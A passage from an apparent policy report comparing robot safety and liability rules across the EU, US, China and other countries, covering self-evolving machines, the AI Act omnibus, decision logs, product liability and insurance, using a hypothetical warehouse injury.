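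No comparable device checks the task. An engineer can tell when a robot is doing something other than "moving castings from the conveyor to the fixture", but a task defined as "helping in the kitchen" could include bringing a toddler a knife. The regulation doesn't limit how broadly the maker may define the task, so a vague definition can weaken the rule. A harmonised standard could require the maker to list the permitted actions, objects and places, and to show that the robot rejects instructions outside the list.

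The regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times to correct" a self-evolving machine to maintain its inherent safety, but it doesn't explain what correcting means. An emergency stop is hardly enough, since the robot would repeat the mistake after restarting. Retraining corrects the mistake but can take weeks, which doesn't fit "at all times". The most practical reading is that someone must always be able to undo what the machine has learned, for instance by restoring the last approved version of the software. The robot would first have to reach a safe state, because replacing its control software while it carries a pan of hot oil would create a new danger.

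Under another rule, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. For example, if the arm beside the inspection bench learns that faster movements increase output, it may take a quicker path, but it must not be able to raise the 250-millimetre-per-second limit in the safety controller.

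It is less clear whether the network's own parameters are "rules" in this sense. If they are, every learning step changes them, and the maker has to show that no such change could be dangerous. If the robot has independent limits on speed and space, the maker can argue that even a badly trained network cannot cause a collision. Without such limits, this requirement nearly bans robots that keep learning while in use. That seems reasonable, since nobody could test each new version before it moved near people.

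Under the regulation, a person also normally has to restart the machine deliberately after any stop. In automatic mode, the machine may restart without intervention if this does not create a hazardous situation.

National authorities can order the maker to fix, withdraw or recall a robot that endangers people, even if it meets all these requirements. This power is useful for learned controllers, whose dangerous behaviour may appear only after sale. Each EU country sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious infringements.

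### How machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

The AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These requirements were due to apply to AI in products from August 2027. AI in a machine is high-risk if the product needs third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. A learned person detector that triggers a robot's only protective stop is the typical case.

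In July 2026 the European Union changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's two lists of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Almost none of them apply directly to products in Section B, and the product law has to contain the equivalent rules.

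It also obliges the Commission to add the missing rules to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Parliament and Council have two months to object and can extend this by two more, so the Commission should adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. Makers would need it much earlier to redesign their products in time.

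The change came late in the legislative process. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the machinery amendment was presented at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Germany pushed hard for the amendment. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* quotes Chancellor Friedrich Merz's promise to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket" where possible.

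### One assessment instead of two

The lawmakers' stated reasons are the possible overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. Industry groups make the point about overlap more strongly. CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* criticises a "double or even triple layer of regulation" for companies that already follow strict product laws, and gives machines with AI-based safety functions as an example. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomes the end of double conformity assessment and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company will save up to €600,000 in the first year.

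That figure is an upper limit, and other estimates are far lower. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs where existing systems, such as those for risk management, can be reused. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. DIGITALEUROPE's maximum is about 15 to 25 times the Commission's estimate, and the two figures are probably based on very different starting points.

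The phrase "double conformity assessment" also overstates the problem. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the maker of a Section A product follows the procedure in the product law, and that single assessment includes the AI requirements. The maker would still have had to satisfy two sets of requirements with different definitions and find a notified body competent in both. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational safety organisation, describes a more convincing case of duplication, in which one company would assess an AI safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation.

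In a position paper written during the negotiations, the German machine makers' association VDMA supported the move to Section B but warned that complicated new provisions were undermining it. VDMA preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers could not agree on a real simplification.

### The trade unions' objection

Trade unions see a loss of protection. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, calls the move a "major regulatory gap" because the AI Act's strictest requirements no longer apply automatically. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* sets out the position of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and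 that workers now face two years without equivalent rules.

The length of that gap is due more to another part of the omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the high-risk requirements would not have applied to it before that date. The delay means workers must wait a year longer than under the original timetable, and it affects lifts and toys as well as robots.

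The main drawback of moving machinery from Section A to Section B is that protection now depends on the Commission. Under Section A, the requirements would have taken effect in August 2028 without further action. Under Section B, if the Commission is late or Parliament objects, August 2028 will pass with no specific AI requirements for machinery. The omnibus has no fallback, though it could simply have applied the AI Act's requirements directly until the delegated act was ready.

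The list of what the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26 of the AI Act. That article requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign supervision to competent people with the necessary authority, and requires employers to inform workers before introducing such a system. The Machinery Regulation mostly covers makers, and although other EU laws require employers to consult workers about new technology and train them to use equipment safely, they don't specifically require a competent supervisor for an AI system.

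The ETUC also feared that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude the forklift's brake, but the final text makes this less likely. The omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects such as convenience or performance, though it still treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. An emergency brake clearly qualifies. A learned controller that could injure someone if it malfunctioned might also qualify, but it would be high-risk only if the machine also needed third-party assessment.

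### What binds makers until 2028

The Machinery Regulation applies in full to manufacturers from 20 January 2027, including its rules on machines that learn and its requirement that a notified body assess safety functions that use machine learning. It sets legal goals, but manufacturers have few detailed methods for meeting them.

In the meantime, a maker that follows AI Act standards is presumed to conform only with the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. The Commission has yet to add those requirements, so the presumption has little effect for now. The AI Act standards are also late, and the omnibus cites their slow preparation as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The ETUC is right that standards can show makers how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

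The main gaps in harmonised standards for robot makers are AI and balancing robots. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standard on AI was available under the Machinery Regulation. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 doesn't fill that gap, because its European annex matches its clauses to the old Machinery Directive, which had no requirements on learning. The ISO standard for balancing robots is still a draft.

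Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise that where no harmonised standard exists, makers must still carry out a risk assessment using current technical standards. They add that makers should consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability. For a learned detector, that could mean following ISO/IEC TR 5469, although doing so gives no presumption of conformity.

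New standards will probably not be ready by August 2028. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. Even at the faster pace, a standard begun in early 2027 would appear in 2031. The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" as a substitute when standards are not ready, and its proposal would clarify when it may do so. These may be the only way to have detailed EU rules on stopping distances and person detection by August 2028.

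### United States

The American standard for industrial robots, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, is voluntary. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots. But an employer who ignores R15.06 can still break the law, because the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

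To enforce the clause, OSHA must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. A published standard helps OSHA show that the hazard was recognised and that a remedy was available. If R15.06 requires a protective stop at the edge of a robot cell and the employer has none, the employer can hardly claim that nobody knew of the danger or how to reduce it.

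R15.06 is less useful to OSHA as evidence when a robot uses a learned controller. It has the same technical content as ISO 10218, which has no clause on how to train or test such controllers, so OSHA would need other evidence that the industry recognises the hazard. A warning in the robot's handbook could provide that evidence. For example, if the handbook tells people to stay two metres from a humanoid because it may fall, an employer who puts a workbench one metre away has a recognised hazard.

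Some general OSHA rules bind employers directly. One requires guards on dangerous machines. Another, the lockout rule, generally requires employers to isolate a machine from its energy sources before servicing and to release or restrain any stored energy. Servicing a humanoid while it stands under power does not meet this rule. The technician has to seat it or hang it from a support before disconnecting the battery, because its raised body also stores energy.

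A factory can make R15.06 binding on a supplier by writing it into the purchase order. If the robot doesn't comply, the factory can refuse it or claim damages. Such contracts may influence robot makers more than OSHA does, since OSHA fines the employer, and its maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025.

Lawsuits add to the pressure to follow industry standards. Injured workers usually cannot sue their employer, because workers' compensation replaces such claims, but they can sue the robot's maker or integrator. In many states, a jury may treat a breach of an industry standard as evidence of carelessness or of a defective design. Following the standard helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Pennsylvania courts, however, exclude evidence of compliance with industry standards from strict liability cases about defective designs.

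Unlike EU law, none of these American measures gives a maker a rule to follow before sale. The American system responds quickly to well-known hazards but slowly to new ones. Workplace law does not cover household robots. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous one, but usually only after the danger has become apparent.

### China

China has recommended standards, which companies may choose to follow, and mandatory ones. Its Standardization Law prohibits companies from making, selling or importing products that fail a mandatory standard. The nine standards that the industry ministry proposed for humanoids on 2 December 2026 would be mandatory, so they could affect foreign makers as much as Chinese ones.

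MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start nine mandatory national standards projects, which may explain why the consultation lasts only a week.

The planned ethics standard is mostly about companionship and privacy. Zhou and Zhang report that a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, obtain the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact, and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. It would also need a one-touch control that switches off its emotional mode. This gives users some control over how the robot behaves toward them, but it isn't an emergency stop, because the robot can still move with that mode off.

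Rules on stopping are more likely to come from the other eight projects. Two of these deal with electrical and mechanical safety, and the rest with subjects such as charging equipment, encryption, data recording and electromagnetic interference (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*). A rule on what a humanoid must do when it loses power or balance would fit best in the mechanical safety standard. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know the machines well, but they have a commercial interest in requirements that their current products already meet.

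The nine projects are part of a much larger programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from August that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, covering subjects such as capability grades, testing and safety. The government wants deployment sooner, with humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. Thousands of robots could therefore be at work before the mandatory standards on their mechanical safety take effect.

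### United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

Northern Ireland follows EU machinery law under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the omnibus's amendments to the Machinery Regulation apply there, but not those to the AI Act. Requirements for AI in robots will therefore apply in Northern Ireland through machinery law.

In Great Britain, makers must follow 2008 regulations based on the old EU directive, and employers must follow the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998. The 1998 regulations require emergency stops where appropriate, and stop controls that bring equipment to a safe condition. A stop control must also switch off all energy sources, but only "if necessary for reasons of health and safety". This wording suits balancing robots better than an unconditional duty to cut the power, because an employer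 can argue that a humanoid is safer with its motors on.

Japan and South Korea have workplace rules written for fixed arms. Japanese employers must put up a fence or take equivalent measures if contact with an industrial robot could endanger workers. South Korea requires a fence at least 1.8 metres high, with safety mats or light curtains where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence. The South Korean labour ministry can waive this requirement for robots that meet Korean or international safety standards. A walking robot that shares an aisle with workers would need such a waiver, but no international standard for balancing robots exists yet.

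The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Rule | Robots covered | Stopping and human control | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machinery Directive | Most robots sold as machinery | Stop controls and emergency stop; no rules on learning | Until 19 January 2027 |
| EU and Northern Ireland | Machinery Regulation | Most robots; household robots uncertain | Emergency stop; self-evolving robots must keep to their defined task and space and remain correctable | From 20 January 2027 |
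| EU and Northern Ireland | Delegated act on high-risk AI | Machinery with high-risk AI | Must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| United States | General duty clause, with R15.06-2025 as evidence | Robots in workplaces | Employers must address recognised hazards; R15.06 describes the stops | In force |
| United States | OSHA lockout rule | Robots in workplaces during servicing | Energy isolated, stored energy released or restrained | In force |
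| China | Planned mandatory ethics standard | Humanoids | Off switch for emotional mode; consent to intimate contact | Comments close 9 December 2026 |
| China | Eight other planned mandatory standards | Humanoids | Mechanical safety standard likeliest to cover stopping | Comments close 9 December 2026 |
| Great Britain | Work equipment regulations of 1998 | Robots in workplaces | Stop controls; emergency stop where appropriate | In force |
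| Japan | Industrial safety ordinance | Industrial robots | Fence or equivalent measures | In force |
| South Korea | Workplace safety rules | Robots in workplaces | Fence of 1.8 metres, or a waiver for robots that meet recognised standards | In force |

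## Records of decisions and responsibility for harm

Most robot safety rules apply before a robot hurts anyone. After an injury, investigators have to find out what happened, and an insurer or a court has to decide who pays.

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm moves boxes from shelves to a conveyor in a warehouse. Its maker bought the learned controller from an AI company, an integrator tuned the controller on the warehouse's boxes, and a contractor in another city supervises the robot by video. A worker leans over the conveyor to free a torn label, and the robot swings a box into the worker's forearm, breaking the bone.

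| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.9 s | The learned controller outputs a movement through the space where the worker is standing |
| −0.5 s | The scanner detects the worker, and the safety controller triggers a protective stop |
| −0.3 s | An alert appears on the supervisor's screen |
| 0 s | The box hits the worker while the arm is still braking |
| 0.1 s | The arm comes to a standstill |
| 1.4 s | The supervisor presses the remote stop |

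The integrator had calculated the scanner's zone for a stop of 0.4 seconds, but the arm took 0.6 seconds to stop. At 0.4 seconds, it would have stopped just before it reached the worker. Who is at fault depends largely on why the stop took longer. The maker may have printed the wrong stopping time in the handbook, the integrator may have tested with half-empty boxes, or the warehouse may have switched to heavier goods.

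### What an investigator needs

| Record | Question it answers | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and scanner data | Was the worker visible, and from when? | Robot maker |
| Versions of the learned controller and safety settings | Which software moved the arm, and who last changed it? | AI company and integrator |
| Instruction | Did someone ask for this movement? | Warehouse |
| Commands to the motors, and their actual positions | Did the arm do what the network commanded? | Robot maker |
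| Limits and monitors triggered | Did the safety functions react in time? | Robot maker |
| Weight of the box | Why did the stop take 0.6 seconds? | Robot maker or warehouse |
| Alerts and stop requests, with times of sending and arrival | Could the supervisor have prevented the injury? | Contractor |

Five companies hold these records, and each might have to pay damages. Their clocks also have to be synchronized. If the contractor's clock is two seconds fast, the supervisor will appear to have responded to the alert in 3.7 seconds instead of 1.7.

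### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder stores time-stamped data on the robot's sensor readings, decisions and motor movements. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

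The draft would help less in the warehouse than its name suggests. It requires the name of the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, but the fields for motor positions, camera images, text commands and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any movement. It also has no standard field for the network's version, a triggered limit or a stop request. A maker could define its own fields for these, but investigators would then have to learn each maker's format, which a standard should make unnecessary.

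Protection against tampering is weak too. Each record ends with a non-cryptographic checksum, which reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. This matters because the company that holds the log may also be liable for the harm. A robot could instead send a short cryptographic fingerprint of its log to an outside body every hour, so that any later change could be detected.

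The team published version 0.1 of the draft for comment, with sample records for a NAO, a small humanoid robot. IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard from a working group that Winfield chaired, grades autonomous systems partly by what they record for accident investigators. Both are voluntary. The nearest mandatory precedent is the EU's requirement, in force since July 2024, that all new cars have event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash.

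Storage limits what a robot can keep. If it records the target and actual positions of 20 motors 100 times a second, at 4 bytes per value, it produces about half a terabyte a year. A single camera that produces one megabyte a second fills the same space in six days. A practical recorder would keep the motor data and overwrite the video every half hour or so, unless a stop or an unexpected contact triggers a save. People nearby also need a save button, because a robot that doesn't detect hitting someone won't save the video.

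### What the Machinery Regulation requires makers to record

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require two kinds of log. The first, for machines in general, covers interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and must remain available for five years after the upload. The second, for self-evolving machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, records data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, which must be kept for one year.

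| Record | Ethical black box draft | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Optional | One year, if part of a safety system's decision |
| Version of the learned controller | No field of its own | Five years, if it counts as safety software |
| Instruction | Optional | Not required |
| Motor commands and positions | Optional | Not required in general |
| Limits triggered | No field of its own | One year, on self-evolving machines |
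| Supervisor's stop request | No field of its own | Five years, if it counts as an "intervention" |

In the warehouse, the one-year log would record when the safety controller triggered the stop, but it would not have to include the network's command 0.4 seconds earlier, which made the stop necessary, because the network performs no safety function. If "self-evolving" excludes networks with frozen parameters, as some lawyers argue, the maker wouldn't have to keep the log.

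The regulation does not define "intervention". In everyday use, the word covers a supervisor's stop. But section 1.1.9 uses it for tampering with hardware or software, and counting five years from an upload makes more sense if the log is about software. If "intervention" has that narrower meaning, the maker does not have to log the supervisor's actions.

The regulation gives an injured person no right to see either log. Both exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This wording probably limits only the purpose of the duty to keep the data, and leaves open whether a court can order the maker to disclose data it has. A maker could still argue that it bars any other use, including in court. The Commission could settle this in its guide to the regulation, but standards cannot.

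Section 1.1.9, which has no such restriction, requires a machine to be able to identify at any time the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. An investigator who reaches the robot before the next update can therefore read the software version from the machine itself. The section sets no period for keeping the evidence.

### The privacy objection

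More recording would help an injured worker but would also put every other worker under surveillance. A safety camera that runs all shift shows who takes long breaks, and an employer could use the footage to discipline staff. In a home, the same camera records children, visitors and arguments. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research on what such a recorder must store, over what period, and how to keep the data private.

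EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. This conflicts with keeping video for years in case someone sues, but it fits a recorder that continually overwrites its footage and saves only the minutes around an incident. The recorder could also encrypt the footage so that opening it requires two keys, one held by the employer and one by a works council or safety authority. Stan reports that China's plans include time limits for deleting data, as well as a standard on data recording and tamper-proof robot identifiers.

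### Why a log seldom explains a learned controller

After an accident, investigators with a complete log could load the same version of the network, give it the recorded image, instruction and joint positions, and check whether it outputs the same movement. Some VLAs start each movement from random numbers, so the log has to include those too. The AI company also has to archive every version of the network. A network with 3 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 6 gigabytes, so five years of monthly versions need only 360 gigabytes.

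If the replay reproduces the swing, investigators can edit the torn label out of the image and run it again. If the arm now avoids the worker, the label influenced the movement, and the maker can use this evidence to find similar scenes. But the test doesn't explain why training produced a network that reacts to a label this way, because the response comes from billions of parameters together.

The black box draft has an optional field for the reason behind each decision. This works for software that follows written rules, which can record "path blocked" because that rule caused the decision. For a vision-language-action model (VLA), a generated explanation may not reflect what made the arm move, so investigators should treat it as a hypothesis to test by replay.

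### The Product Liability Directive

An injured person can often win a claim without knowing why the network failed. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products first marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original text excluded products marketed on that day, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction included them. The 1985 directive still applies to robots first marketed before then.

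Software now counts as a product in its own right, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, so the worker can claim from the AI company as well as the robot maker if the learned controller was defective and made the robot defective. Each company can be liable for the whole amount, and they settle the shares between themselves. The AI company can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions.

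A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so arguing that nobody could have predicted a robot's movement is a poor defence. Courts also consider foreseeable misuse. If warehouses often overload such robots, a court could expect the robot to weigh each box and refuse any that is too heavy for it to stop in time.

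Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the manufacturer knew. Engineers know that networks can fail in unfamiliar scenes, so a manufacturer that never thought of torn labels would probably lose this argument. Countries may remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

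Under another recital, which may matter more for fleets, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The directive does not specify how this applies to software, but robots that run the same version of a network have at least as much in common as products from one production line. One successful claim could therefore make later ones much easier.

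### Getting the evidence

The worker has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the worker has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile the data in a form the worker can understand. The court can order disclosure even of trade secrets, though it can restrict who sees them.

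The court must also presume certain facts unless the defendant disproves them:

| What the worker shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | A defect |
| The robot was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of injury | That the defect caused the injury |
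| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

According to a recital, the second row covers a robot that lacks the logging required by law. This is also a reason to think that lawmakers expected such logs to matter in court, whatever "exclusively" means in the Machinery Regulation. The last row helps most with learned controllers, because the worker doesn't have to explain how the network works or why that makes the proof difficult.

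The evidence may be gone by the time an injured worker asks for it. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, but the maker may delete data on the robot's safety decisions after one year. A worker who spends 18 months in treatment before seeing a lawyer may find that the maker has lawfully erased the log. Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so the court may be unable to penalise the maker for not producing it. The worker's lawyer should write to every company involved in the first weeks after the injury and ask it to preserve its data. A better rule would require makers to keep the data for at least three years after any reported injury.

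The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the contractor holds the record of the alert and the worker sues only the robot maker, the court may have no power to order the contractor to hand it over.

### Updates and later changes

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after sale. That defence no longer applies if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the robot safe. The manufacturer has this control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. A robot maker that sends out a new neural network every month is therefore responsible for defects in each version.

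The integrator's liability depends on whether the robot maker agreed to the tuning. If the maker agreed, the tuned network stays within the maker's control and the maker remains liable. If the integrator substantially modified the robot without the maker's consent and then put it into service, the integrator counts as a manufacturer. The directive takes its definition of "substantial" from product safety law, so the Machinery Regulation's narrow definition applies. Tuning that the maker neither planned nor approved, and that required no new safeguards, could therefore be outside the maker's control without being a substantial modification. The worker could still argue that the integrator developed the tuned network and is liable as its manufacturer.

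If the warehouse never installs a safety update, the robot maker is not liable for the lack of it. A maker that knows of a dangerous flaw would do better to prevent the robot from starting without the update than to rely on this exception.

Remote supervision is only partly covered. A digital service counts as a component if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions, so the alert software probably qualifies. A mistake by the supervisor is not covered, and the worker would have to claim against the contractor under national negligence law. A robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection can itself be defective.

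Member countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will be late. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its bill in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

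### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive gives injured people little recourse against companies that only use a robot, such as the warehouse, or that monitor it. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second law to help people who sue over someone's fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, this law would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and created a rebuttable presumption of causality. If the warehouse had ignored the maker's weight limit, the worker would still have had to prove that mistake, but a court could then have presumed that it caused what the AI did.

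The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). That argument is weak, because without a directive each country applies its own fault rules anyway. A stronger reason for having no directive is that the new Product Liability Directive already covers the most important defendants. Parliament's consumer protection committee also considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

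The dispute has since resumed, with the Commission defending the withdrawal in October 2026 after lawmakers called for the directive's revival (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

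### The same injury in the United States

In the United States, workers' compensation would pay first. The employer's insurer covers the medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, but pays nothing for pain and suffering. In return, the worker usually cannot sue the employer or a colleague. This rule protects both the warehouse and the remote supervisor if the warehouse employs the supervisor. If a contractor employs the supervisor, the worker can sue the contractor for negligence over the same late button press.

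The worker can also sue the robot maker, the integrator and the AI company. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness, while strict product liability requires proof of a defect. If the alleged defect is in the design, many states expect the worker to show that a safer alternative was feasible. In this case the alternative might be a speed limit whenever someone is near the conveyor, which is easier to prove than a flaw in the network. Courts have not settled when software supplied on its own counts as a product, so the claim against the AI company is less certain than in the EU.

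Suppose the jury sets the damages at $1 million and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the maker, 20 percent each to the integrator and the employer, and 10 percent to the contractor. In some states each defendant pays only its own share and the employer is immune, so the worker receives $800,000. In others the worker can collect the full $1 million from the maker. The compensation insurer can usually recover its payments from the money the worker collects.

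American courts give the worker better access to evidence. Lawyers can demand documents from the other side and from companies that are not part of the case. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant data, and if it destroys that data on purpose, a judge may tell the jury to assume the data would have hurt the company's case. But no general federal rule requires a robot to record its decisions.

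| Company | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable for defects without fault, including in updates it controls | Strict liability for defects, or negligence |
| AI company | Liable without fault for a defective model | Less certain; negligence or product liability |
| Integrator | Liable as a manufacturer after a substantial modification; otherwise mostly national law | Negligence, sometimes product liability |
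| Contractor | Mostly national law on fault | Negligence |
| Employer | National accident insurance or fault rules | Workers' compensation, usually no lawsuit |

Congress has several AI liability proposals before it. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to hold makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable, mainly in response to cyberattacks.

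### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability for operators, whoever runs a robot would pay for the harm it causes, even if the robot was not defective and nobody was careless. The European Parliament called for this rule for high-risk AI in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, advocates a similar system that holds a single operator responsible. The study found that neither the new directive nor the withdrawn one deals adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

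Holding the operator liable gives the injured person one company to claim from, so they don't need the log to find out which of five companies was responsible. The operator can then recover the money from the others through its contracts and lawyers. But a small warehouse may be unable to check the network or win a dispute with a large AI company. It would then pay for mistakes that only the developers could have prevented, and the developers would have less reason to prevent them.

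Strict liability would also add little for many workers, because accident insurance in countries such as Germany already pays them regardless of fault. It would help visitors, shoppers and passers-by much more, so it makes most sense to apply it first to robots in public places, with a guaranteed right for the operator to recover its costs from the manufacturer.

A right to compensation is worth little if the company that owes it is bankrupt. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament also supported compulsory insurance, according to the CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. Most countries already require insurance for cars, but robot fleets are harder to insure because one bad update can injure many people at once. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone in a year. If the injuries are independent,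 there will be one a year on average, and six or more in about one year out of 1,700. If the risk comes entirely from a 1 percent chance of a bad update that injures 100 people, the average is the same, but the insurer has to be able to pay 100 claims at once.

If insurance were mandatory, insurers would probably charge high premiums or exclude software updates, which are the risk that needs cover. A government could limit this problem by requiring insurance only up to a fixed sum per fleet and paying claims above it from a fund that all robot makers finance. Insurers would also need accident data to set premiums, and little exists.

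### Incident reports and a responsible person

Existing channels for such data are slow or incomplete. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU countries send the Commission information about accidents and serious close calls only every five years, to help it decide which machines need stricter assessment. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but the Commission has until August 2028 to introduce an equivalent duty for machinery. In the United States, employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. OSHA might never learn about the warehouse worker's broken arm if a clinic treated it without a hospital admission.

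A useful reporting duty would include near misses, such as a stop that took longer than the handbook states. If the warehouse robot had taken 0.6 seconds to stop on ten earlier occasions with nobody in reach, reports of those stops could have prevented the injury. Companies may hesitate to report because a lawyer could use the report against them. Aviation deals with this by keeping near-miss reports confidential and giving the people who file them limited protection from penalties. Reports of injuries should remain public.

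Reports also need to include hours of operation. A fleet with 12 incidents in 3 million hours has 4 incidents per million hours, while a fleet with 3 incidents in 100,000 hours has 30 per million. Judged by incident counts alone, the safer fleet looks four times as dangerous. Mandatory reporting seems the easiest of the proposals to justify, because it costs little and the others depend on the data it produces.

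The ethical black box draft requires the record to name a responsible person. This helps in the first hour after an accident, when someone has to halt the robot and save its video. But the name can mislead, because a warehouse might enter a shift manager who has no power over the network or the size of the scanner's zone. The record should name someone who can stop the fleet and order the data preserved, and the law should treat that person as a contact, not as the person to blame.

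### Why lawmakers rejected robots as legal persons

The same 2017 resolution asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that could be responsible for damage they cause. The idea was meant for cases in which a robot's decision harms someone and no human is clearly at fault. Companies are already legal persons, so in principle a legal person doesn't have to be human.

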